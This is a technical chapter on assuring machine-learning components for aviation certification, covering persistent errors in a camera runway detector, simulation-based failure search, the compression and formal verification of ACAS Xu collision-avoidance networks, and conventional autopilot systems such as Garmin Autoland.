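For a large network, ε can be too big to be useful. Durand and colleagues trained their runway detector, which has tens of millions of weights, on 28,442 images. With that much data, even a network with only a million weights would have an ε of about 20, or 2,000 percentage points, under the simplest textbook bound, introduced with EASA's objectives. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound gives no information.

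The textbook bound is this loose because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced. A large network can memorise randomly labelled pictures, and it will then do no better than chance on new ones. A bound based only on network size must cover that case, even when the actual network has learned something useful. Sharper bounds take account of the training method or how far the network can be compressed. Some of them give error rates below 100%, but a claim near 10⁻⁴ is much harder to support.

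Developers can also freeze the network and measure its error on new pictures, as Pai does. EASA's landing example combines this measurement with bounds based on the network's complexity. It also keeps all pictures from one landing in the same data set and reserves some runways for testing, so that the network cannot score well by memorizing a runway. These precautions are sensible, but a bound on the average error per picture does not show how errors are distributed among landing approaches.

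### When one wrong picture follows another

Suppose a landing network misreads 1% of pictures, and its guidance becomes dangerous only after ten errors in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that it misreads all ten pictures in a given run is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is far lower than any aviation safety target requires.

Suppose one approach in 10,000 takes place in conditions that make the network wrong about every picture, such as low sun shining into the camera or snow hiding the edges of the runway.

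| Wrong pictures in a row needed for a failure | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if one approach in 10,000 has persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 1.01 × 10⁻² |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |

Requiring more than three pictures barely reduces the failure probability, which stays near 10⁻⁴ per approach. Better average accuracy doesn't help either. If developers reduce the ordinary error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the failure probability calculated by assuming independent errors falls to 10⁻³⁰, but the persistent errors remain.

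An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the persistent conditions raise the average error rate only from 1% to 1.01%. Testers would need about 30,000 approaches to have a 95% chance of meeting the conditions at least once. A failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach would use up the whole target that Durand and colleagues set for the runway detector. If the failure condition were hazardous and the aircraft made about one approach per flight hour, that probability would be 1,000 times too high.

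The calculation can also fail when errors last a second or two. Suppose that when the network gets one picture wrong, it also gets the next one wrong 90% of the time. The probability of ten wrong in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%. Engineers can estimate this persistence from recorded flights, and Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long their network's errors remained correlated. Such measurements describe ordinary approaches well, but they may not show how long errors would last in a condition that no recorded flight encountered.

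Their study shows two problems that could cause errors to persist from one picture to the next. In one picture, trees hide the corners of the runway. On the second test flight, the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made the pictures darker than the scene looked to the people on board.

The flight tests were far too few to measure how often this matters. The project flew 18 approaches in Florida in March 2021, some to test robustness, and the report concludes that the system performed well and its failures were well understood. Even 18 perfect approaches would only show that the failure rate was below about 15%. According to a company press release carried by AVweb (2022), the system identified both runways it had been trained on and runways it had not. This is evidence that the system generalizes usefully, but it does little to show whether the system can meet a target of 10⁻⁴.

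Durand and colleagues reduced one source of persistent error by training their detector on all 65 airports where Xwing's cargo airline operated, along with alternate airports. They call this "healthy" overfitting. It suits an operator with fixed routes, because a network that makes an error on a runway will probably repeat it on every visit. However, this approach reduces the added value for an operator that wants to land anywhere.

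The test set has 3,488 pictures from only nine flights, so the picture count can be misleading. If none of the nine flights met a persistent condition, the 95% upper bound on the share of flights that meet one would be about 28%.

### Searching for the conditions that cause failure

Collecting tens of thousands of real approaches is expensive, so Durand and colleagues look for failures in simulation. They use a method called Bayesian safety validation, which treats the network as a black box. A simulator first generates images for a few combinations of conditions, and the network succeeds or fails on each. A simple statistical model then predicts how the network would perform in untested conditions. The method uses these predictions to choose the next tests, focusing on the boundary between success and failure. Finally, it estimates the failure probability by weighting each predicted failure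 by how often its conditions should occur in service.

The demonstration varied only the approach angle, centred on three degrees, and the distance to the runway, up to four nautical miles. The team stopped after 33 iterations so that the example would not meet its target. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the allowed 10⁻⁴.

The team says an applicant could improve the network, but its developers should learn only in general terms how it failed, so that the test stays independent. An applicant could also restrict the conditions of use. Most of the failures occurred far from the runway, and the team suggests that the detector could meet the target if it operated only within two nautical miles.

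Restricting guidance to the last two miles takes little assurance work but gives up some of the added value. In the distribution the team assumed, about 18% of the situations lie beyond that distance. On a three-degree approach at 90 knots, guidance would begin about 640 feet above the runway and cover the last 80 seconds. This may be enough for a backup or a final check, but an aircraft without a pilot would need something else to guide it to that point.

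The estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ appears to be the probability that the detector fails in one randomly chosen situation during an approach, while the target applies to the whole approach. A detector that fails only at long range may fail in many situations and still find the runway on every approach, whereas one that fails because of the light may fail throughout an approach. An applicant would have to define how many pictures the detector can miss the runway in before the approach counts as failed, as Pai did for signs, and then simulate complete approaches.

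The method also depends on the simulator and the choice of conditions. Direct testing would need about 30,000 successful approaches to support an error rate of 10⁻⁴, so an estimate from a few dozen or a few hundred simulated tests depends mostly on the statistical model. The team recommends checking the predicted boundary in real flights. But the search cannot find failures caused by low sun or wet tarmac if the chosen conditions leave them out. The method is therefore more reliable for rejecting a design, or showing where to restrict it, than for proving that it meets the target. In 2023, the team reported that the work was supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

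### Filters and input checks

Other parts of the system can help the network meet the target. At ten pictures a second, a one-minute approach produces 600 pictures. With an error rate of 1%, the network will get about six of them wrong, and the chance of at least one error is 99.8%, so the system needs some form of filter. EASA says the filter in its example controls how errors depend on time and prevents their probabilities from building up over an approach.

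A common choice is a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction of how the aircraft should have moved. If one picture places the aircraft 50 metres to the left of where it was a tenth of a second earlier, the filter can give that picture little weight. The filter cannot easily correct an error that persists from one picture to the next. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, for example, every measurement may be consistent with the one before.

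Averaging has the same limit. If each position has a typical random error of 10 metres and the errors are independent, averaging 25 positions reduces the typical error to 2 metres. But if all 25 are wrong by the same 10 metres, the average is too. A filter that assumes independent errors will still report an uncertainty of about 2 metres, so a monitor that checks the reported uncertainty will not switch the guidance off.

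Input checks instead withhold guidance when they recognise a condition that would make it wrong, and the pilot gets a warning and lands by eye. If a check recognises 90% of the persistent conditions in the earlier example, undetected wrong guidance falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per approach. Durand and colleagues add output checks, which test whether the network is confident, whether the detected corners could belong to a runway, whether it is the expected runway, and whether the position has jumped.

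Proving that a check catches 90% of the dangerous conditions is difficult because they are rare. The check would have to recognise all of 29 independent examples. If the conditions occur in one in 10,000 approaches, developers would have to record about 290,000 approaches to collect that many. They can simulate the conditions they already know about, but the unknown ones matter most. EASA's example adds no separate layer of protection because it assumes that the applicant can fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. That assumption seems optimistic for persistent errors.

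### When a second sensor replaces the network

A satellite receiver can provide a stronger check than a second network processing the same scene, because its errors are more likely to be independent of the camera's. Low sun that blinds the camera, for example, does not affect the satellite signal. If the satellite position is wrong in a way that matches the camera's error on one approach in 1,000, the probability of undetected wrong guidance falls from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻⁷ per approach. Developers can also assure the receiver and the comparison by conventional methods.

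When the two disagree, the comparison does not show which is right. In good visibility, the pilot can look at the runway or go around. An aircraft without a pilot needs a third source, such as an ILS, to resolve the disagreement.

The second sensor's precision limits which errors the check can catch. Suppose guidance is dangerous when it is more than 10 metres to one side of the runway's centreline. A receiver that guarantees its position to within 40 metres will reveal that the network's guidance leads to a taxiway 150 metres away, but will not reliably catch an error of 20 metres. The developers must still use evidence about the network itself to prove that errors between 10 and 40 metres are rare enough. A receiver that guarantees its position to within 5 metres would catch the 20-metre error too, but it could also guide the aircraft to the centreline by itself. If it is just as good vertically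 and always available, the network is unnecessary.

The network is still useful when the satellite signal fails, but its output can then no longer be checked against that signal. Suppose this happens on one approach in 1,000, and the pilot uses the camera's guidance only then. With a network error rate of 10⁻⁴, the probability of wrong guidance is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷ per approach, so using the network only as a backup could make even the target for a hazardous failure condition achievable. However, the camera would then provide guidance on only one approach in 1,000. The 10⁻⁷ figure is also an average over all approaches, and jamming can affect one region for months. A pilot who flies there every day would face a risk of wrong guidance close to 10⁻⁴ on each approach.

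The two sensors can also swap roles, with the satellite receiver guiding the aircraft and the camera warning the pilot if the runway is not where the satellite position implies it should be. A persistent camera error would then cause a false alarm, or otherwise matter only if the satellite position was also wrong. This arrangement adds less than a complete landing system, but it could reveal a faked satellite signal that the receiver may be unable to detect by itself. It is probably the easiest use of the camera to justify on an aircraft that already has precise satellite guidance.

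## Drone collision avoidance: neural networks in place of lookup tables

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, it advises turning left or right. Its designers already have a conventional solution, a set of lookup tables that score every possible turn in every situation. Neural networks can reproduce the tables in about a thousandth of the memory, and this saving is almost the only benefit of using machine learning.

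The system belongs to the ACAS X family. Another member, ACAS Xa, is intended to replace TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry.

### How engineers compute the tables

An encounter has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

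Engineers model the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. They set a large penalty for a near collision and smaller ones for unnecessary alerts. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the end of the encounter. In its textbook form, the score of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

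R is the immediate reward or penalty, P is the probability of reaching state s′ next, and the maximum is the score of the best action a′ available in s′. An action that makes a collision likely therefore scores poorly even ten seconds before the collision. In flight, the system selects the action with the highest score.

The tables are large because the number of states is the product of the number of values for each variable. Seven variables with ten values each would make ten million states. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives the output of the original calculation as hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers then remove states where the scores vary smoothly, which shrinks the table by a factor of 180. That leaves 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take 2.4 GB at four bytes per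 number. Some later accounts, such as a talk by Pagetti (2023), give 4 GB.

### From gigabytes to megabytes

Kyle Julian and colleagues first proposed replacing the tables with a neural network in 2016. In a 2018 study, they explained that modern hardware can hold 2 GB, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so they wanted the system to run on older computers. They estimated that anything below 120 MB would fit.

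A conventional method therefore only had to shrink the table by a factor of 20. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four would halve the table, and had not noticeably reduced performance in an earlier version of ACAS Xa. Compressing blocks of identical scores was enough for ACAS Xa, but the tables for horizontal turns are much larger. Another method exploited symmetries in the table, but could not save enough space without harming performance. Decision trees, which are also learned but are easier to read than neural networks, gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states when kept to 100 MB or less.

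A single neural network of 2.4 MB disagreed with the table in only 2% of states. Part of the improvement came from how the developers trained it. Two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change which one the network selects. The developers therefore penalised errors more heavily when the errors lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. The network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turn advisories with ordinary training and 90–94% with the modified penalty.

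The single network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. The developers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories, and these ran slightly faster than the table. Readers can check the memory figure against the prototype networks that other researchers later studied. Each has six layers of 50 nodes, so all 45 contain about 600,000 numbers, which take up 2.4 MB.

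Julian and colleagues then compared the table with successive versions of the networks in ten million simulated encounters.

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters in which the advice reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 2.70% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.846 | 4.75% |
| After removing a sudden jump in the training scores | 1.564 | 4.35% |
| After training with the score adjustments used in flight | 1.451 | 3.14% |

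The first set led to 25% more near collisions than the table, even though its advisories had looked like a good approximation when the developers plotted them. The final set led to slightly fewer than the table, but the difference was about 21 near collisions out of more than 1,400 in ten million encounters, which could easily be chance. The networks are best regarded as equally safe in simulation and slightly worse at keeping to one direction.

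### What the standard uses, and at what level

RTCA published DO-386, the performance standard for ACAS Xu, in December 2020. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the controller that RTCA's committee developed takes its advisories from lookup tables, and the 45 networks are an alternative design. *DeepSafe* (2017) had described the FAA as "exploring" that alternative. Studies up to 2026 still describe the networks as prototypes, and there is no published evidence of a version in service, so in practice the tables remain the chosen design so far.

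Those studies do not establish the assurance level. A wrong advisory could turn the drone towards an aircraft with people aboard, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the possible result as catastrophic. A safety assessment might classify the failure as less severe, because the advice matters only when the aircraft are already dangerously close. On the scale for large aircraft, a catastrophic or hazardous failure condition requires DAL A or B, which is above EASA's limit.

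### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification proves mathematically that a component has a property for every input in a given range. The ACAS Xu networks suit it unusually well. Each has only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" as a few inequalities. The lookup table also gives an answer for every state on its grid, which avoids the usual difficulty of specifying what a learned function should do.

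*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for such networks, which consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged (on) and turns a negative number into zero (off). If an engineer knew which ReLUs were on, the network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could then find an input that satisfied a set of conditions or show that none existed. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

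Reluplex avoids trying most of these combinations. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and during the search the output variable need not equal the ReLU of the input variable. The study illustrates the procedure with a toy network in which one ReLU receives the input x, a second receives −x, and the network's output is the sum of their outputs. Reluplex is used to check whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

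1. Every variable starts at zero, so the output is too low. The algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. To keep the sum correct, it raises the number coming out of the first ReLU to 0.5. The number going in is still zero, so that ReLU is now inconsistent.
3. It repairs the ReLU by raising the number going in to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5.
4. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and correctly produces zero. Every condition holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer.

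The algorithm never had to consider a ReLU's on and off cases separately. In a larger network, it splits a ReLU into these two cases only after trying to repair it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after the algorithm had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, each of the others had only one possible state.

To prove a property, engineers ask Reluplex for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds throughout the range, including between the table's grid points. The study tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

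| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
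| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Found a violation | 11.1 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and simulations had also shown it. The developers planned to retrain the network, and every proof about the old weights would then have to be repeated for the new ones.

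Of the 36 networks tested, 35 failed another property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder was distant and slow. The developers accepted the failures because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. An engineer therefore still has to decide whether a violation means the network or the property is wrong.

The proofs could also be wrong because Reluplex saves time by using ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It measures and limits the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer. An applicant would have to rule out such errors before relying on the proof in place of tests.

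### Correct advice and safe flight

Each property in the table concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of them, because the network advises again each second as the drone turns and the geometry changes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They started from every state that counts as a near collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the networks' advice could have led there from a safe distance.

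They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even under these favorable assumptions, they found encounters in which the prototype networks led to a collision. With tighter restrictions on the drone's speed, they could prove that a version with rounded inputs was safe.

Cofer (2023) reports a similar surprise. He and two colleagues checked a collision avoidance network with Marabou, another verification tool, and found that the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

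In the simulations, which included sensor noise, the table itself led to about 1.5 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, and a perfect copy would repeat them. Agreement with the table therefore shows that the network is no worse than the conventional solution, but someone still has to show that the conventional solution is good enough.

A proof also depends on the mathematical model of the network and its surroundings. For example, a proof that assumes an intruder aircraft flies straight gives little assurance about one that turns. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which uses ACAS Xu as an example, requires developers to demonstrate that the model is valid.

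### Why the proofs do not extend to images

Verification tools have improved since Reluplex, which needs exponentially more computation as the network grows. Some now save time by calculating a range that is certain to contain the network's output, without finding the exact limits, but that range may be too wide to settle the question. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026, cites a comparison of tools for collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete (always able to reach an answer) and able to handle large problems.

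*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) aims to extend the method to convolutional networks, the kind most often used for images. Faster tools would help, but the properties are also hard to state. The runway-sign reader's pictures are 128 by 128 pixels, so each colour picture is a list of 49,152 numbers. No set of inequalities separates the lists that show a sign from those that do not. There is also no table of correct answers to compare with the network's output.

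Engineers can instead prove local robustness, meaning that the network's output for a given picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. For the landing network, this could rule out errors caused by slight sensor noise in the tested pictures. It would not cover fog, low sun or a different runway, which change the pixels far more and could make errors persist through an approach.

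Even for ACAS Xu, local robustness is not always the right requirement. Near the boundary between "weak left" and "clear of conflict", a tiny change in distance should change the advice. *DeepSafe* found small input changes that altered an ACAS Xu network's output, but experts on the system considered them borderline cases of little importance.

### Using the table where the network is wrong

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed combining a neural network with a small lookup table. They divided the input space into boxes along the original table's grid lines and used verification tools to check whether every advisory the network could produce in each box agreed with that table. Where the tools could not confirm agreement, the designers kept the original entry in a smaller table, called the safety net. In flight, the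 system uses a conventional check to determine whether the safety net covers the current situation. If it does, the system uses the stored entry. Otherwise, it runs the network.

This is a runtime monitor that only has to detect the cases where the designers have already found that the network may be wrong, so it does not have to check the network's output in flight. The designers could find those cases in advance only because a complete conventional solution existed. AVSI had warned that simple monitors work best where such a solution exists, which is also where machine learning usually adds little.

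According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the fallback tables took up only 162 kB in one configuration and 39 kB in another. These figures cover one slice of the problem, with both speeds fixed and the aircraft at the same altitude. The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. If they agreed as often with the full score table, storing all five scores for the other 5% would take about 120 MB, the entire memory budget for older computers.

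In the 2026 study, a team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built complete safety nets for two simplified open-source prototypes, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. The team rounded each situation to the nearest grid point before consulting the network or the fallback table, so it could check the network by running it at every grid point, without a tool like Reluplex. At the speeds measured on an ordinary processor, this would take less than a minute for the horizontal prototype and about half an hour for the vertical one.

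Each prototype only has to return an advisory for each grid point, so a simpler list with one byte per point would do the same job. The last row of the table below gives the list's calculated size.

| | Horizontal prototype | Vertical prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement between network and table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
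| Memory for the fallback table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total for the hybrid | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The plain list is less than half the size of the horizontal hybrid and less than a sixth of the size of the vertical one. It needs no training and gives exactly the same advice. The DLR team estimates that storing the fallback entries more compactly would reduce the vertical hybrid to about 20 MiB. But the plain list can also be compacted, to 17.4 MiB, because the vertical prototype has only nine advisories and each fits in half a byte. The team's comparison with a 4 GiB table makes the networks look more useful than they are, because that table includes scores that the hybrid doesn't store.

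The same calculation for the 120 million states of the full ACAS Xu table gives 45 MB at three bits per advisory, well below the 120 MB limit. However, the real system needs the scores. Because its sensors are imperfect, it combines the scores for several possible intruder positions, weighting each by how likely that position is. It also combines scores when there are several intruders. Julian and colleagues' networks reproduce the scores, which a list of advisories does not contain.

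Julian and colleagues attributed some of the network's successes in simulation to its smooth output, which changes gradually between grid points where the table's output jumps. A network that receives only rounded inputs loses this advantage. Damour's method covers the space between the points, but it needs proofs for every box instead of a quick check of each grid point.

### Building the certification argument

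*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau et al., 2022) applies the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 to ACAS Xu. Its argument is an assurance case, which breaks a claim such as "the component is fit for use" into smaller claims and links each to its evidence. The central claim for the hybrid is that its output agrees with the lookup table everywhere, because the safety net corrects any remaining disagreement.

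Because the standard was unfinished, Gabreau and colleagues warned that they had interpreted a draft freely and that parts of their argument might have to change. A later workshop programme from ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, lists a talk on an "exact implementation" of ACAS Xu under the same standard.

The hybrid makes some of EASA's hardest objectives easier to meet, including the generalisation bound. A network that uses only rounded inputs never receives an input outside its training data, so the DLR team can replace the loose statistical bound with a comparison of the network and the table on every input. The developers also need no separate test data or hand labelling, because the table labels every state. Most learned approximations of an existing algorithm also avoid hand labelling, since the algorithm can label as many examples as the developers want. But a complete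 comparison is possible only if the inputs are few enough to enumerate.

EASA's criticality limit would still apply to the hybrid even if the developers had checked every input it could receive. The limit seems too strict for this design, because the evidence usually missing for a neural network is available.

### What the saved memory is worth

The value of a smaller program depends on the aircraft. An older aircraft may have a certified computer with no room for the tables, and replacing it means certifying new hardware. A new drone needs a certified computer anyway, so its designers can specify enough memory from the start. The DLR team says a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. The full score tables are about five times too large for that, whereas Julian and colleagues needed to shrink them by a factor of 20. Storing the scores as two-byte numbers would provide part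 of the fivefold reduction.

In the earlier invented example, the extra assurance cost of a learned component at DAL B was €15 million, or €37,500 per aircraft for 400 aircraft. Even if the authority accepted the network, the network would save money only if a computer large enough for the tables cost over €37,500 more per aircraft, including its share of the hardware certification. The hybrid might need less assurance work, but its developers would also have to build and assure the fallback table and the check that selects it.

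The tables are the better choice for a new drone. The case for a network is stronger for a large fleet of older aircraft whose computers cannot hold the tables, provided the system needs the scores and the safety assessment puts the function at DAL C or below.

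## Aircraft automation built without machine learning

For drone collision avoidance, conventional lookup tables were usually a better choice than neural networks. Two American companies have also chosen conventional software over machine learning for a much larger task, flying a whole aircraft with no pilot on board. Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan cargo aircraft, and Wisk is developing an electric air taxi. Garmin's Autoland, which lands a small aircraft when its pilot cannot, is already in service and seems to rely on hand-written rules too.

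### Why the developers avoided learning

Robert Rose, Reliable's chief executive, told the American business aviation association NBAA, "We don't use AI on the airplane." His reason was that the company's algorithms have to meet the FAA's safety standards and existing regulations. Rose was familiar with the technology. According to Fortune (2020), he had developed autopilot technology at Tesla before he co-founded Reliable in 2017. Fortune also reported that the founders saw regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to self-flying aircraft.

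Rose also told NBAA that a prototype might fail on one mission in 100, but a certifiable system could fail only once in 100 million hours. By the 3/T calculation, proving that through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or almost 700 years for fifty aircraft flying continuously. Reliable therefore needs evidence from the software itself, which conventional code can supply. Public accounts of the three products don't give their DALs. On the scale for large aircraft, one failure in 100 million hours lies between the targets for hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, which suggests DAL A or B. Both are above EASA's limit, though small aircraft may qualify for lower levels.

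Wisk states on its web page *Autonomy, explained* that autonomy "isn't artificial intelligence or machine learning". It describes its decision-making software as logic-driven and procedural, and gives reliable, deterministic outcomes as the benefit. A frozen neural network is also deterministic, because it always produces the same output from the same input. The stronger reason to prefer written procedures is that reviewers can trace them to requirements. Wisk describes decision-making more fully than perception, and does not explain how software turns sensor data into a list of nearby aircraft.

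The evidence about Autoland is less direct. *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, a Plane & Pilot article whose writer met Garmin's engineers, describes decision trees and algorithms that weigh different factors. According to Twin & Turbine, Garmin's display software team developed the algorithms for decisions, routing and landing. This sounds like conventional software, but neither article rules out machine learning or gives a reason for avoiding it. Autoland is therefore probably a good example of what written rules can do, but it is not proof that Garmin considered machine learning and rejected it.

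Aviation Today (2020) reported that Wes Ryan, then the FAA's technology lead for pilotless aircraft, called Autoland the closest thing to artificial intelligence in new aircraft systems. He may not have meant machine learning, since the definition of AI in EASA's 2024 concept paper also includes knowledge-based (symbolic) AI. EASA adds there that aviation's high safety standards push "certain applicants", whom it does not name, towards a renewed set of knowledge-based approaches, although most of the applications it receives still use learning. These applicants avoid learning assurance, but AI guidance may still apply to them because Proposed Issue 03 also covers symbolic AI.

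### Written rules, stored data and radar

Autoland starts when someone presses a button or when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then looks for an airport with a runway long and wide enough for the aircraft and a GPS approach (a published path to the runway) that includes vertical guidance. AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System* (2019) lists weather, terrain, obstacles and aircraft performance among the other factors. According to Plane & Pilot, Autoland chooses an airport in three-tenths of a second.

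Such rules suit certification because their effects are easy to trace and test. Suppose the software rejects any runway that is too short, then adds one point for each minute of flight and eight points for a tailwind, and picks the option with the lowest score. An airport 12 minutes away with a tailwind scores 20, so the software instead picks one 16 minutes away without a tailwind. A reviewer can trace the eight points to a requirement, ask a pilot whether the penalty is sensible, and test cases on either side of the point where two airports' scores tie.

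Reliable's autopilot stays engaged from engine start to shutdown. Most autopilots cannot taxi, take off or land (AIN, 2023). Airliners that land automatically usually depend on radio equipment on the ground, but Reliable's navigation system does not. Navigation systems of this kind usually combine satellite positions with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation so that the system can still estimate its position during a short loss of signal. Rose says the system also checks the terrain and rejects any flight plan that would take the aircraft into it.

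Reliable Robotics combines its own radar with ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, to avoid other aircraft. It tested the combination for the FAA around an airport in Hollister, California, and found that the algorithm behaved differently near the airport than en route. The company considers this adjustment important because pilots approaching an airport have to fit in with local traffic.

Wisk also divides the work into layers. *Self-Flying Aircraft* says that planners separate flights before take-off, air traffic control separates them in the air, and onboard sensors trigger predetermined avoidance manoeuvres if a conflict remains. The company says it builds on technology that accounts for more than 93% of automated pilot functions on commercial flights. That percentage is a share of functions that are already automated, so it does not measure how much of a pilot's job the technology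 can take over.

### What the designs give up

| | Garmin Autoland | Reliable's Caravan | Wisk's air taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it lands | Airports with a suitable GPS approach | Existing airports, without modifications | Prepared pads, reached by predefined routes |
| How it deals with other traffic | Announces its intentions by radio so that others can keep clear | Radar and ACAS X | Flight planning, air traffic control, radar and other sensors |
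| Human role | Pilots can take back control if they are able to | A remote pilot supervises the flight and talks to controllers | A ground supervisor oversees up to three aircraft |

A navigation system can find the centre of a runway without detecting a truck parked there. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*, an article on a trade blog, describes hard limits on how Autoland handles traffic, runway closures and new instructions from controllers. These limits are acceptable in an emergency, when controllers can clear the way and the alternative may be an aircraft with nobody flying it, but a daily cargo flight cannot expect the same priority.

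Reliable's remote pilot therefore answers air traffic control and takes responsibility for the flight. *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026) describes a link through two satellite networks, with ground radio in busy areas such as around airports. One network uses geostationary satellites, about 36,000 km up. Data sent to the pilot through such a satellite and the command sent back travel at least 144,000 km in total, which takes about half a second, a short time compared with the pilot's reaction time. Losing the link would be much more serious than this delay, because the aircraft would have to continue without the pilot, who makes up for its limits.

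Wisk relies more on equipment at the landing site. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) describes a 100-foot-square steel test pad at Hollister fitted with Wisk's own transceivers. Wisk will use them to test precision navigation in low or zero visibility, and also plans landings without GPS. If this works, the transceivers could do part of the job that other developers want to give to a camera and a neural network.

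Each new site needs its own transceivers, while developers pay to assure a network once and can then use it at many sites. In the earlier invented example, machine learning added €15 million to the assurance cost at DAL B. If equipping a pad costs €100,000, also an invented figure, and an authority accepts the network, the network becomes cheaper only beyond 150 pads. An air taxi operator with 20 pads in one city should buy the transceivers. A rescue service that may land anywhere cannot equip its sites in advance, so this comparison does not apply to it.

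### Certification in late 2026

Autoland is the only one of the three in service. The FAA first certified it in May 2020, and Garmin said in October 2026 that more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Daleo, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026). Walsh counts more than 15 models (*Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, 2026). One of the latest is the Pilatus PC-12 Pro, for which the FAA and EASA had approved Autoland by late September (Ryan, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, 2026).

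The approval depended partly on limiting where and how pilots could use Autoland. Wes Ryan called these limits the key to letting everyone gain experience with it safely. In Corporate Jet Investor's *The greatest achievement*, a Garmin representative describes demonstrating each subsystem, such as flap and landing gear extension, and developing an automatic throttle for each type of aircraft. Even so, AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland* portrayed the first certification as challenging and unusually cautious. These accounts do not show whether the FAA imposed special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel design features that existing rules do not cover.

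SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes the only recorded emergency activation of Autoland. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure, and Autoland took over and landed it near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take back control. The landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but one success is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so confidence in Autoland still has to come from the certification evidence.

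Reliable's certification plan, which the FAA accepted in 2023, relies on existing rules for normal and transport category aircraft and needs no special conditions or exemptions, according to the company's announcement in Robotics & Automation News (2023). Co-founder Frefel said this would let the company and the FAA move faster. But the existing rules did not provide a way to show compliance for every new function. Revolution.Aero's *FAA accepts Reliable Robotics certification plan in full* reported that Reliable was still agreeing issue papers with the FAA to establish means of compliance for its navigation, taxiing, take-off and landing functions. An issue paper serves much the same purpose as EASA's Certification Review Item. In April 2026, Reliable Robotics said the FAA had accepted its means of compliance and closed the issue papers, so the company could concentrate on delivering the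 evidence.

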